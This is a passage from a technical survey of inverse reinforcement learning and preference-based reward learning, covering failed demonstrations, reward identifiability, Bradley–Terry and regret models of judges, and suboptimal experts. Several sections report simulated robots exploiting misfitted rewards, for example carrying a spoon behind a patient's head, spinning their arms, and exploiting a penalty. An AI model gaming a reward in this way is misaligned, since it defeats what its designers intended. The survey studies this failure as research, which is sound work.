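The learner that used failures earned more of the successful agent's reward than ordinary IRL in all three scenarios, over 20 runs of 60 iterations, with successful and failed demonstrations from five starting states each. In the complementary scenario, it also hit the obstacle less often than the successful agent, which had no reason to avoid it. In the contrasting scenario, it still earned more than ordinary IRL when the successes came from as many as 2,000 starting states and the failures from only five.

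The results were similar in a simulated factory with 512 states, where the agent has to shape, paint and join parts.

For a more realistic test, they recorded 47 trajectories of an expert driving a telepresence robot politely around a person. For safety, they collected the 59 failures in a simulator, by deliberately running into people, following them or standing too close. Nobody knows the true reward for this task, so they ran ordinary IRL on each set of trajectories, treated the two inferred rewards as the truth and generated new demonstrations from them. The learner that was also given failures again did substantially better on the reward inferred from the expert's trajectories. This shows that the method works with realistic movements, but it was tested against rewards that IRL had inferred.

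All of these tests measure performance. The closest thing to a test of whether the true reward was recovered is a plot of the learned rewards in the contrasting scenario. The reward from ordinary IRL is flat around the obstacle, while the reward learned with failures is low there, like the true reward. This is encouraging, but it is only one plot, with no measure of the distance between rewards that accounts for potential shaping.

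Shiarlis and colleagues motivate the method partly with the example of people learning to drive by trial and error, whose early attempts fall short. But the simulated failures in their tests come from agents that competently pursue another reward, and even the telepresence failures were deliberate.

### Good and bad data without an environment to practise in

Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, compare whole patterns of behaviour instead of feature counts. Their method, ContraDICE, learns from recorded data alone. It works with the visitation distribution d, which gives the share of time (discounted) that a policy spends taking each action in each state. It looks for the policy that minimises

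KL(d ‖ d_good) − α KL(d ‖ d_bad),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and α is now the weight on avoiding the bad data.

Subtracting a divergence usually makes such a problem hard, because the result can have many separate low points. Hoang and colleagues prove that this one stays convex, so that any low point is the lowest, as long as α is at most 1. Writing out the two divergences shows why:

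(1 − α) Σ d log d − Σ d (log d_good − α log d_bad).

The second sum is linear in d. The first is convex, and its coefficient is nonnegative when α is at most 1. The proof relies on the logarithm in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and Hoang and colleagues note that convexity can fail for other divergences.

Unlike Shiarlis and colleagues' method, this one doesn't require the learner to match the expert. Suppose the expert spends 40%, 40% and 20% of its time on three actions, and the bad demonstrator spends 10%, 40% and 50%. If the environment allows any mixture and α is 0.5, the learner's distribution at the minimum is proportional to d_good²/d_bad, or about 77%, 19% and 4%. The expert uses the first two actions equally, but even with more data the learner would use the second about half as often as the expert does, because the bad demonstrator also uses it often.

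Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on 18 datasets from nine simulated tasks, including control of walking robots and a robot hand. Each dataset had one labelled expert trajectory, 10 or 25 labelled bad ones, and a large unlabelled pool that mixed poor runs with some expert ones. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a reference expert, ContraDICE averaged 94 with the bad data and about 79 without it. The best earlier method, which used no bad data, scored 57.

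The demonstrations labelled "bad" here are mostly mediocre or random. On the four locomotion tasks, the labelled bad runs added about 19 points when they came from a half-trained policy and about 10 when from a random one. Avoiding the half-trained policy probably helped so much, even though it was attempting the right task, because the bad runs came from the same source as most of the unlabelled pool and so taught the learner which part of the pool to discount.

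These scores measure performance in the environment that supplied the data. ContraDICE also computes something like a reward, and at α = 1 its objective becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with log(d_good/d_bad) as the reward. But how often a demonstrator visits a state depends on the environment's dynamics, so there is little reason to expect this log-ratio to represent what the expert wanted, and Hoang and colleagues don't test whether it does.

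### Failures that the learner produces itself

*Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2018) uses the learner's own failed attempts. A person divides a task into subgoals, the learner attempts each part, and the person demonstrates only the parts the learner struggles with. The failed attempts go into a version of Shiarlis and colleagues' method that can use a neural network for the reward.

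The observer trained this kind of learner and so already knows why it acted as it did. The learner's behaviour can reveal something about the environment, but any information about the expert's reward has to come from the person or process that decides the attempt failed.

The same is true of TW-CRL (Time-Weighted Contrastive Reward Learning), which Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) designed for tasks with trap states. A trap state is one from which every action leads to another trap state, so the agent can never reach the goal. For example, a robot enters a trap state when it pushes an object off the table. The environment gives no explicit penalty for this, and successful demonstrations alone don't show the learner which states are traps.

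Li and colleagues begin with successful demonstrations and train a first reward and policy on them. The policy then produces new trajectories, some of which fail, and the reward and policy are trained again on everything so far. In practice they treat the end of any failed trajectory as a trap, although an attempt may simply have run out of time. Earlier states are less likely to be traps, so a state at step t of a trajectory with T steps gets the weight

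w(t) = 1 − [1 − (e^(kt) − 1)/(e^(kT) − 1)]^t,

where k is a constant that the designer chooses. With T = 10 and k = 0.5, the weights at steps 2, 5 and 8 are 0.02, 0.33 and 0.97. A neural network then learns to predict +w(t) for states in successes and −w(t) for states in failures. Early states, which say little about the outcome, end up with a reward near zero.

TW-CRL earned a higher average return than six other methods in seven of eight simulated environments and practically tied for first in the eighth. The gains were largest where mistakes were hard to undo. In the harder of two mazes with traps, it averaged 201, against 114 for the next best method, and in the pushing task it averaged −35 against −76. On a simple car-on-a-hill task, it led by only 94.2 to 94.0. In the easier maze, learning from both successes and failures was faster than learning from either alone and reached a slightly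 higher return. The difference was larger in the harder maze.

Li and colleagues' plots of the learned rewards for the easier maze show that TW-CRL gives the traps low values, while three standard IRL methods do not. The TW-CRL agent also explored a shortcut that appeared in none of the 35 demonstrations. When the goal could appear anywhere in the maze, instead of only in the cell used for the demonstrations, the average return fell only from 253 to 221.

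Good performance here does not mean that the true reward has been recovered. Li and colleagues describe the traps as carrying no explicit penalty, so a learned reward that punishes them differs from the environment's. It combines the agent's goal with the obstacles to reaching it. If someone later put a ladder in a pit, an agent following the true reward could take a shortcut through it, but one following the learned reward might still avoid it.

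TW-CRL also needs labels showing which attempts succeeded. For tasks without a clear goal, Li and colleagues call an attempt a success if its total reward exceeds a threshold, so the labels depend on the reward that an observer in IRL is trying to infer.

### Do failures reduce the ambiguity?

Shiarlis and colleagues argue that failures reduce the ambiguity about the reward, but in one natural case they can't. This conclusion is an inference from Cao and colleagues' theorem about noisy experts and does not appear in any of the papers on failures above.

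Suppose an observer has unlimited data from a noisy expert with reward R, covering every state. By the theorem, every other reward R′ that fits is R plus potential shaping with some potential Φ. Now add unlimited data from a second noisy agent in the same environment, with a known noise level, that pursues the exact opposite of the true reward. If the true reward is R′, this agent pursues

−R′(s, a) = −R(s, a) + γE[−Φ(s′)] − (−Φ(s)).

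Negating the shaped reward gives −R plus a shaping term with potential −Φ. Shaping does not change a noisy agent's policy, so the opposite agent behaves the same way whichever candidate is true. The observer could calculate the opposite agent's policy from the expert's without observing it.

In the two-state environment with noise level λ = 1, the opposite agent stays in state 1 with probability 0.54 and leaves state 2 with probability 0.76, whether it pursues the negative of the staying reward or the negative of the arriving reward.

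Labelling an attempt as a failure also adds nothing here if "failure" means that it returned less than the expert gets from the same starting state. Shaping changes both returns by the same amount, so the observer could have predicted the label. A label does add information if it compares the return with a fixed standard. For example, if someone says that starting in state 2 and staying there returns less than 1, this rules out the staying reward, under which the return is 2, but not the arriving reward, under which it is 0. Like the ban on a single step, this label gives information about the level of the reward, which behaviour doesn't reveal.

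Real observers never have unlimited data, and an opposite agent can then help a great deal. With λ = 0.1, the expert stays in state 1 about once in 150 visits but almost never leaves state 2. A few thousand observations therefore show how bad the first mistake is, but not the second. An opposite agent with the same noise stays in state 1 57% of the time. After allowing for the noise, this means that staying there forever and making one trip to state 2 and back are worth the same to it. If a and b are the rewards for staying in and moving out of state 1, and d is the reward for leaving state 2, then

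2a = b + 0.5d + 0.5a.

With c as the reward for staying in state 2, the expert's action gaps are 0.5(b + c) − a in state 1 and 1.5c − 0.5b − d in state 2. Substituting d = 3a − 2b makes the second gap exactly three times the first. The observer can now work out that leaving state 2 costs 1.5 from a few thousand observations instead of millions. (This relies on the failing agent really wanting the exact opposite, which few people who fail at something do.)

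Failures also help when they include states the expert avoids. If an expert keeps well away from an obstacle, its demonstrations give almost no evidence about how bad a collision would be, which is probably why ordinary IRL learned a flat reward there in Shiarlis and colleagues' plot. If the expert can't reach some states from where it starts, even unlimited expert demonstrations won't cover them, and the argument above doesn't apply.

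Failures can help more when the expert is optimal, because an optimal expert provides only inequalities on the reward. A perfectly opposite agent provides different inequalities, which ruled out the fine for leaving state 2. Xie, Li and Zhang use failures in a similar way in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They derive half-spaces, each the set of rewards on one side of a linear inequality, from the conditions for a policy to be optimal.

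The information in a failed attempt depends on how it is labelled. If an observer already knows that the expert is optimal, the label "no better than the expert" adds nothing, because no attempt could be better. The constant reward still fits. The label "worse than the expert" excludes the constant reward and any other reward under which the attempt and the expert tie, but very little else. For example, a reward of 0.001 for staying in state 2 and 0 for everything else still fits. The observer learns how much worse the attempt was only if the demonstrator's shortfall is stated.

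## Comparisons between two pieces of behaviour

When a judge says which of two pieces of behaviour is better, the observer no longer has to guess what the worse one is being compared with. The judge also doesn't need to be able to do the task. For example, someone who can't ride a unicycle can still tell which of two riders did better.

Akrour and colleagues learned from such comparisons in 2012, and Christiano and colleagues made the approach widely known in 2017 with *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. A person watches pairs of short clips and picks the better clip in each. A program fits a reward function to these choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for behaviour that earns a high reward under that function. Developers of language models use the same approach, with two answers to a prompt in place of two clips.

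### The Bradley–Terry model

To fit a reward to preferences, the observer has to assume how one depends on the other. Most of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which comes from a 1952 paper on ranking things by comparing them in pairs. It is the exponential rule from Jeon and colleagues' account with only two options. If fragments A and B have returns G(A) and G(B), the judge prefers A with probability

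exp(βG(A)) / [exp(βG(A)) + exp(βG(B))].

The log-odds that a judge prefers A to B are β[G(A) − G(B)], where G is the return. With β = 1, the judge prefers A 50% of the time if the returns are equal, 73% if A's return is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3.

For any candidate reward, the model gives the probability of each of the judge's answers. The program adjusts the reward to maximize the product of these probabilities. As with a noisy expert, the observer needs to know β to learn the scale of the reward.

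### What unlimited comparisons determine

Suppose β is known and a judge compares every possible pair of fragments, each a finite run of steps, often enough to reveal the exact preference probabilities. Skalse and colleagues showed that these probabilities determine the reward of every step that can occur in the environment. When the judge compares a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is 0, the log-odds divided by β equal the reward for that step. Changing these rewards by potential shaping, or even by adding a constant, would therefore change the preference probabilities.

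Comparing fragments of different lengths can reveal a constant added to every reward, as can comparing a fragment with an empty one, though an empty fragment is unnatural to judge. Adding c to every reward raises the return of a one-step fragment by c and that of a two-step fragment by (1 + γ)c, which changes how often the judge prefers one to the other. If all fragments have the same length, the constant cancels.

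Comparisons of whole trajectories reveal less. Shaping with a potential Φ changes a trajectory's return by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so the change cancels when both trajectories start from states with the same potential. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of whole trajectories determine the reward up to shaping with a potential that is equal across all starting states, and any change to steps the agent can never reach. If there is only one starting state, every potential meets this condition, so the comparisons identify the reward no more precisely than demonstrations from a noisy expert.

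In the two-state environment, a single comparison between steps distinguishes the staying reward from the arriving reward. Under the staying reward, staying in state 2 earns 1 and moving out of state 1 earns 0. Under the arriving reward, these values are reversed. With β = 1, the judge prefers staying in state 2 in 73% of comparisons under the staying reward and 27% under the arriving reward. An expert's behaviour can't supply this evidence, because no expert has to choose between an action in state 1 and an action in state 2.

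Comparing whole trajectories from state 1 can't distinguish the two rewards, because each trajectory has the same return under both. If some trajectories start in state 2, the judge can also compare staying there forever with starting in state 1 and moving to state 2. Staying has the higher return under the staying reward (2 against 1) and the lower return under the arriving reward (0 against 1).

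Comparisons have another advantage when the reward depends on the next state. An expert chooses an action before knowing where it will lead, so the choice reveals only the average reward over the possible next states. A judge sees where the action led and can respond differently to each outcome. Comparisons can therefore identify this kind of reward, which the results on several environments had to exclude.

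### Why a perfect judge reveals less

A judge who never makes a mistake reveals only the order of the returns. Under the staying reward, such a judge always prefers staying in state 2 to any other single step, and would do the same if the reward for staying were 0.001 or 1,000.

Skalse and colleagues show that perfect comparisons of fragments never determine the scale of the reward. In some environments, they determine everything except the scale, because comparisons of longer fragments fix the ratios between rewards. In others, the comparisons are consistent with any change that keeps the rewards in the same order and leaves zero at zero.

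A perfect judge's rankings don't reveal the relative sizes of the differences in reward, which can affect which action is best. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a choice between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a risky one that is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. The risk is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. A perfect judge who sees the outcomes ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. A noisy judge with β = 0.1 would prefer winning to playing safe 71% of the time if the prize is 9 and 75% of the time if it is 11, so the observer could tell whether to take the risk.

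Noise in the judge's choices helps identify the reward function, as it does with a noisy expert, because worse mistakes are rarer, and the Bradley–Terry model specifies how much rarer. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having enough data to measure how often the judge prefers each option.

An observer can also learn the relative sizes of rewards by asking a perfect judge about gambles. If the judge must choose between a certain 0 and an even chance of winning the prize or losing 10, it takes the gamble only if the prize is worth more than 10. Perfect answers about all gambles over whole trajectories determine the reward up to its scale and the shaping that comparisons of whole trajectories cannot detect. Amin and Singh similarly offered an optimal agent a choice between a state and a gamble.

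### Judging the decision instead of the outcome

The results so far assume that the judge adds up the rewards in each clip and ignores everything else. Knox and colleagues call this sum the partial return, and doubt that people judge this way. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash. The other shows a car that escapes a likely crash and only scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

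Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, which is the sum of the action gaps along the fragment. If transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, the regret of a fragment is

V(first state) − [partial return + V(last state)],

where V is the best return available from a state. The values of the states in between cancel. A judge who uses regret therefore takes account of where the clip leaves the car. The rest of the model stays the same, with log-odds that depend on the difference in regret instead of the difference in return.

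With this judge, comparisons no longer separate the staying and arriving rewards. Moving out of state 1 and staying in state 2 are both the best available actions, so neither involves any regret, and the judge is indifferent. The table shows how often each judge prefers the first option, with β = 1 and with later steps discounted as usual:

| First option, against second option | Partial return, staying reward | Partial return, arriving reward | Regret, either reward |
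|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in 2, against move out of 1 | 73% | 27% | 50% |
| Stay in 1, against move out of 2 | 50% | 88% | 73% |
| From 1, move and stay forever, against never moving | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Start in 2 and stay forever, against start in 1, move and stay forever | 73% | 27% | 50% |

No other comparison would help, because potential shaping leaves every action gap unchanged. With unlimited data, comparisons from a noisy regret judge reveal only these gaps, which demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational expert already reveal. This follows from the definitions, though Knox and colleagues don't put it this way. Comparisons may still be more practical than demonstrations, since the observer can show a judge mistakes that a good expert almost never makes.

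### Two meanings of "identifiable"

Knox and colleagues prove that regret comparisons identify the reward and that partial-return comparisons sometimes don't. This is consistent with the opposite-sounding conclusion above because they use a weaker definition of "identifiable", which requires only that the inferred reward and discount factor lead to the same optimal policies as the true ones. The staying and arriving rewards are equally good answers by this standard.

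The proof for regret relies on the fact that a fragment has zero regret exactly when every action in it is a best action. The judge ranks these fragments highest, so the observer can identify the best actions in every state. The argument holds whether the judge is perfect or noisy.

Partial return fails the test under conditions that Skalse and colleagues' theorem on noisy fragments excludes. One is a perfect judge, as in the choice between the safe action and the gamble. With such a judge, partial return can fail even without chance if all the fragments have the same length. Suppose a robot can leave a building directly, with a penalty of 10, or by a route of two steps with equal penalties. A judge who compares single steps prefers a step of the longer route to the direct exit whether the penalty per step is 4 or 6. But the longer route's total penalty is 8 in the first case and 12 in the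 second, so it is the better way out only in the first case.

Comparisons between fragments of equal length also can't reveal a constant added to every reward, even when the judge is noisy. The constant doesn't change which behaviour is best if the task never ends or always lasts the same time, but it can if the agent affects when the task ends. Suppose a robot loses 1 for every step before it reaches a goal. If 2 is added to each reward, the robot gains 1 per step instead and does best by avoiding the goal for as long as possible. Knox and colleagues report that learning from partial return performed catastrophically in such tasks until they added a fix for the constant. In a later study with people, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), additional pairs of fragments reduced the problem and made near-optimal behaviour more common in every dataset.

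Comparisons between single steps also leave the discount factor γ undetermined, because the partial return of a single step is just its immediate reward and doesn't depend on how the agent should weigh future rewards. In the two-state environment, suppose staying in state 1 gives a reward of 1, staying in state 2 gives 1.5 and moving gives 0. Moving from state 1 to state 2 is then worthwhile only if γ is above 2/3. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by taking γ as known. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known applications to language models treat a whole response as one step.

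### How people actually compare

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online for a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. A van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and lost 1 or 2 for each move, depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these rewards as sums of money, practised the game and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. After excluding people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

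Regret predicted the answers better than partial return did. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving a typical answer a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, so neither model came close to fully describing how people chose. In pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, which is more direct evidence that they looked beyond the rewards in the clip.

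Rewards fitted with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted with the partial-return model when there were few preferences, but both always did so with larger samples. However, Knox and colleagues had collected part of the data specifically to help the partial-return model, which did worse than moving at random without those data. The participants also knew the reward function, so the experiment shows how people judge progress towards a stated goal. They may judge differently when the goal is their own.

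*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies what happens when people judge by regret but a program assumes they judge by partial return. The program mistakes the negative of each action gap for a reward. In the two-state environment, it would infer −0.5 for staying in state 1, −1.5 for leaving state 2, and 0 for the two best actions, perhaps with a constant added.

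This reward differs from the true one only by shaping, so it still leads to the right behaviour in the original environment. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* suggests this as a reason that fitting with partial return worked well on answers from people trained to judge by regret. But the inferred reward doesn't transfer to the rewired environment, where an agent that follows it will choose "move" in state 1 forever, just as it would under the arriving reward.

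### Judges who overlook things

The Bradley–Terry model assumes the same β for every pair, but some differences are much easier to notice than others. Two answers to a medical question may seem equally good because they are, or because the judge missed a wrong dose in one of them. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, allows for this by writing the log-odds for each pair as

default + attention × difference in reward.

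The default is a tendency unrelated to the reward, such as picking whichever option comes first. Attention is a non-negative number that can vary from pair to pair.

Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate the reward, the attention and the defaults. For any reward, some choice of defaults reproduces the judge's answers exactly. Suppose that 73% of the time a judge prefers staying in state 2 to moving out of state 1, so the log-odds are 1. The staying reward fits this with an attention of 1 and no default, and the arriving reward fits it with the same attention and a default of 2 in favour of staying, since 2 − 1 = 1. The argument is similar to Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that any reward fits any policy if the planner is unknown.

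Assuming that there are no defaults helps, but if attention can still take any positive value for each pair, a reward fits as long as it favours the option that the judge chose more often. The frequencies then don't show how large the difference in reward is. A noisy judge no longer has an advantage over a perfect one, because that advantage depended on knowing how the noise works.

An observer who assumes equal attention anyway can even get the order wrong. In Xing's example, items A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. The majority prefers the better item in every pair, but a Bradley–Terry fit to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B above A because B beats C much more often than A does.

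The observer can sometimes detect the problem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C must equal the log-odds of A over C. Here the sum is 2.4 and the log-odds of A over C are 0.4, so no reward fits all three comparisons. But passing this check doesn't show that the fitted reward is right. If judges steadily prefer concise answers, whatever their quality, a single reward can fit the comparisons perfectly while giving brevity the credit meant for quality.

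Xing ran a version of the check on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The analysis covered 32 models and 15,001 votes, excluding ties. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was inconsistent with any single score per model, while sampling error alone would be expected to produce 2.5% (p = 0.008). The misfit is real but small, and it weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side. Xing notes that it could come from combining votes by different people on different prompts, so it isn't specific evidence of limited attention.

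More votes don't solve the identification problem. Where votes do help, low attention makes each one less informative. When attention is known and there is no default, the number of votes needed to tell which option is better grows as 1/(attention × difference)², so halving the attention requires about four times as many votes.

Response times may provide some of the missing information. Xing analysed 31,854 trials from an existing experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times gave a little information about the size of the difference, and single choices gave almost none. But judging angles is much simpler than judging a medical answer. I expect someone who overlooks a wrong dose to answer quickly, which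 would make the response time misleading as well as the choice.

### Split votes and refusals to choose

When several judges vote on the same pair, a split vote can also mean that they want different things. The Bradley–Terry model can represent this only by making the two rewards nearly equal. An alternative is to give each answer a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, which represents how much judges differ about it. If these rewards follow a normal distribution, the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on

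(r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²).

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that a model that gives each answer a mean and a standard deviation is not identifiable from comparisons. Adding a constant to every mean leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, and so does doubling all the means and standard deviations together. Because of this second change, a standard deviation of 2 has no meaning by itself.

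They solve this by collecting two further labels for each answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. They call these labels anchors. Unlike the anchor actions in economics, whose reward the analyst assumes, these labels are additional evidence. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer exceeds them 84% and 50% of the time. If its quality is normally distributed, the low threshold is one standard deviation below the mean and the high threshold is at the mean, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1.

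Fang and colleagues prove that two anchors are enough, but not that two are necessary. Their proof identifies the reward from the anchors without using the comparisons, much as a failure label with a fixed standard revealed the level of the reward when behaviour couldn't. In the experiments, the anchor labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. The method outperformed the alternatives on four datasets with divided votes, but the level and spread it recovers are only as meaningful as those labels.

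A judge may also be unable to choose because each option is better in a different way, such as a fast but risky drive and a slow but safe one. Researchers usually discard such answers. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, keep them as evidence that the judge has more than one objective, and infer a separate reward for each. This makes the fitting harder. They require a model to behave in certain ways, such as making "incomparable" the most likely answer when the objectives conflict strongly, and prove that with two or more objectives, no such model has a loss that is convex in the differences between the options. An algorithm may therefore settle on a solution that isn't the best one.

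### Good predictions, bad behaviour

A fitted reward can predict preferences very well and still produce bad behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, demonstrated this in three simulated tasks: reaching a target with a robot arm, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. They generated trajectories by adding different amounts of randomness to an expert's actions, and labelled the pairs with the true reward, so the judge made no mistakes. They then fitted a neural network to 52,326 comparisons and trained a robot on the resulting reward:

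| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success with fitted reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the fitted reward gave the bad policy a higher score than the policy trained on the true reward, so the bad behaviour came from the fitted reward and not from a failure of the training algorithm to optimise it.

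In the feeding task, nearly all the trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front. The network learned to reward moving the spoon in that direction rather than bringing it close to the mouth, so the robot carried it past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, good trajectories happened to involve slightly faster arm movements, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

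This doesn't contradict Skalse and colleagues' theorem, which requires comparisons of every possible fragment. Suppose that in the two-state environment the agent never leaves state 2 in any of the compared fragments. The comparisons then don't constrain the reward for leaving. If the network assigns it a reward of 3 and gets the rest of the staying reward right, its predictions for similar fragments will be perfect. But an agent trained on this reward will go back and forth between the states, since that returns 4 from state 2 while staying there returns 2.

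More comparisons from the same source may not cover the missing behaviour. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate only from 0% to 1% for scratching and from 4% to 10% for reaching. The feeding robot improved much more, from 6% to 60%. In a fourth task, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the larger datasets produced a reward that roughly agreed with the true one. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the true reward being simple, as it depends almost entirely on forward speed.

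They also varied the network's inputs. Removing joint angles and speeds, which have no effect on the true reward, greatly improved performance on the reaching task, while removing relevant information made performance much worse. In one version of the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the network had information about the food. Without that information, it succeeded only 4% of the time, because it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, so the network needed this information to infer the goal even though the robot could do the task without it.

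A judge who followed the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs, yet the resulting policies performed far worse than those from a perfect judge. In theory, noise of a known form is an advantage, but the theory assumes that the observer knows how often the judge prefers each option in a pair. Here each pair had only one label, which could be wrong.

Checking predictions on new pairs from the same source does not reveal these failures. In the reaching task, a larger network matched the true reward more closely on the trajectories used for the comparisons, but less closely on the behaviour the robot then learned. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) studies this problem, which it calls "reward confusion", and relates it to earlier experiments with the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right and agents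 learned to run right instead of getting the coin.

As a possible remedy, Tien and colleagues tried penalising the robot for behaving in ways that the comparisons didn't cover, but it learned to exploit the penalty as well, and performance fell further. Another possible remedy is to show the judge what the robot does after training, collect new comparisons and fit the reward again. A judge who saw the spoon behind the patient's head could mark that as worse than feeding. Tien and colleagues note that this approach is popular, but they explored it only in a preliminary way.

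## Demonstrators of different quality

Judging clips one pair at a time is slow, and an observer often already knows that some demonstrators are better than others, for instance that one racing driver is a professional and another a beginner. The observer can state how far each demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible return, or rank the demonstrators from worst to best.

### A shortfall is a sum of action gaps

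Poiani, Curti and colleagues use racing drivers as their example of the first approach in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their observer sees an optimal expert and some weaker demonstrators. For each weaker demonstrator, the observer knows a number ξ such that, from any starting state, the demonstrator's expected return is at most ξ below the expert's.

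An optimal expert alone leaves the action gaps free, as long as none is negative. A stated shortfall restricts them. To see how, write each reward as −gap(s, a) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)] and add up the demonstrator's return from s₀. The V terms cancel along the way, except for V(s₀), which leaves

V(s₀) − demonstrator's return = E[gap(s₀, a₀) + γ gap(s₁, a₁) + γ² gap(s₂, a₂) + …].

The left-hand side is the shortfall, so requiring it to be at most ξ gives one linear inequality on the gaps for each starting state. Poiani and colleagues prove that a reward fits all the evidence if and only if it makes the expert optimal and its gaps satisfy these inequalities.

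In the two-state environment, suppose the weaker demonstrator always stays. Starting in state 1, it takes an action with gap g at every step, so its shortfall is g + 0.5g + 0.25g + … = 2g. Under both the staying and the arriving reward, g is 0.5 and the shortfall is 1. An observer who is told that the demonstrator is at most ξ worse can conclude that g is at most ξ/2. The demonstrator never leaves state 2, so it provides no information about the gap there.

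(The arriving reward, with its −2, breaks Poiani and colleagues' rule that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the worked example here ignores limits on the size of rewards.)

The inequality affects only actions that the weaker demonstrator takes and the expert avoids, so a demonstrator who copies the expert adds nothing. A ξ of 1/(1 − γ) or more also adds nothing, because the shortfall can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The most useful demonstrator behaves very differently from the expert but earns almost as much reward.

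Poiani and colleagues illustrate this with two actions that lead to the same place. The expert takes the first action, which shows only that its reward is at least as high as the second's and so leaves half of all possible pairs of rewards. A second demonstrator with ξ = 0.5 who takes the other action rules out a quarter of the remaining pairs. With ξ = 0.1, the same demonstrator would rule out about four fifths of them.

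### "At most" and "at least"

An upper bound on the shortfall means that the demonstrator's mistakes lose little reward. It can't exclude the constant reward, under which no mistake loses any reward. Poiani and colleagues note that their theory applies equally to lower bounds. For example, if the demonstrator who always stays is at least δ worse than the expert from state 1, then g is at least δ/2.

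| What the observer hears about the demonstrator, starting in state 1 | Gap for staying in state 1 | Constant reward | Staying and arriving rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 or more | fits | fit |
| At most 1 worse | 0 to 0.5 | fits | fit |
| Worse than the expert | above 0 | ruled out | fit |
| At least 1 worse | 0.5 or more | ruled out | fit |
| Exactly 1 worse | 0.5 | ruled out | fit |

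A bare failure label corresponds to the third row. "At least 1 worse" also excludes the tiny rewards that such a label lets through.

No row distinguishes the staying reward from the arriving reward. No other stated shortfall could either, because V no longer appears in the equation above.

Exact shortfalls can determine all the gaps, though. Suppose a second demonstrator always moves. Starting in state 2, it loses the gap for leaving state 2 at every other step, so its shortfall is 4/3 of that gap. If the observer is told that this shortfall is 2, it can infer that the gap is 1.5. The observer then knows both gaps, which is as much as a noisy expert with a known noise level reveals. This method doesn't assume any rule for how demonstrators make mistakes, but someone has to supply both shortfalls.

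### The cost in samples

Poiani and colleagues also calculate how much data an observer needs to estimate the feasible reward set. In their model, the observer can pick any state and action, see one sampled next state, and see one action from each demonstrator in that state. With S states, A actions, a permitted error of ε and a permitted probability of failure p, the number of these queries must in the worst case grow at least as fast as

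SA(S + log(1/p)) / (ε²(1 − γ)²).

This is the cost with an optimal expert alone. The weaker demonstrators add a second requirement, which applies when q = ξ/π_min is below 1:

q²S log(1/p) / (ε²π_min).

Here π_min is roughly the lowest probability with which a weaker demonstrator takes any of its actions, and ξ is the largest stated shortfall. Rare actions require more data because the limit on a gap depends on how often the demonstrator takes the action. Suppose a demonstrator falls short by at most 0.01 and makes a certain mistake 2% of the time in its starting state, which it never revisits. The gap is then at most 0.5. An observer who estimated the frequency as 1% would put the limit at 1.

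The second requirement is seldom the larger one. Ignoring constants, with γ = 0.9 and ten actions, it can exceed the first only if π_min is below about 0.001. But a query counts once no matter how many demonstrators answer it, so the amount of demonstration still grows with the number of demonstrators. When ξ/π_min is at most 1, spreading the queries evenly over all states and actions is close to optimal. These are also the cases where small shortfalls exclude the most rewards.

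### Without an optimal demonstrator

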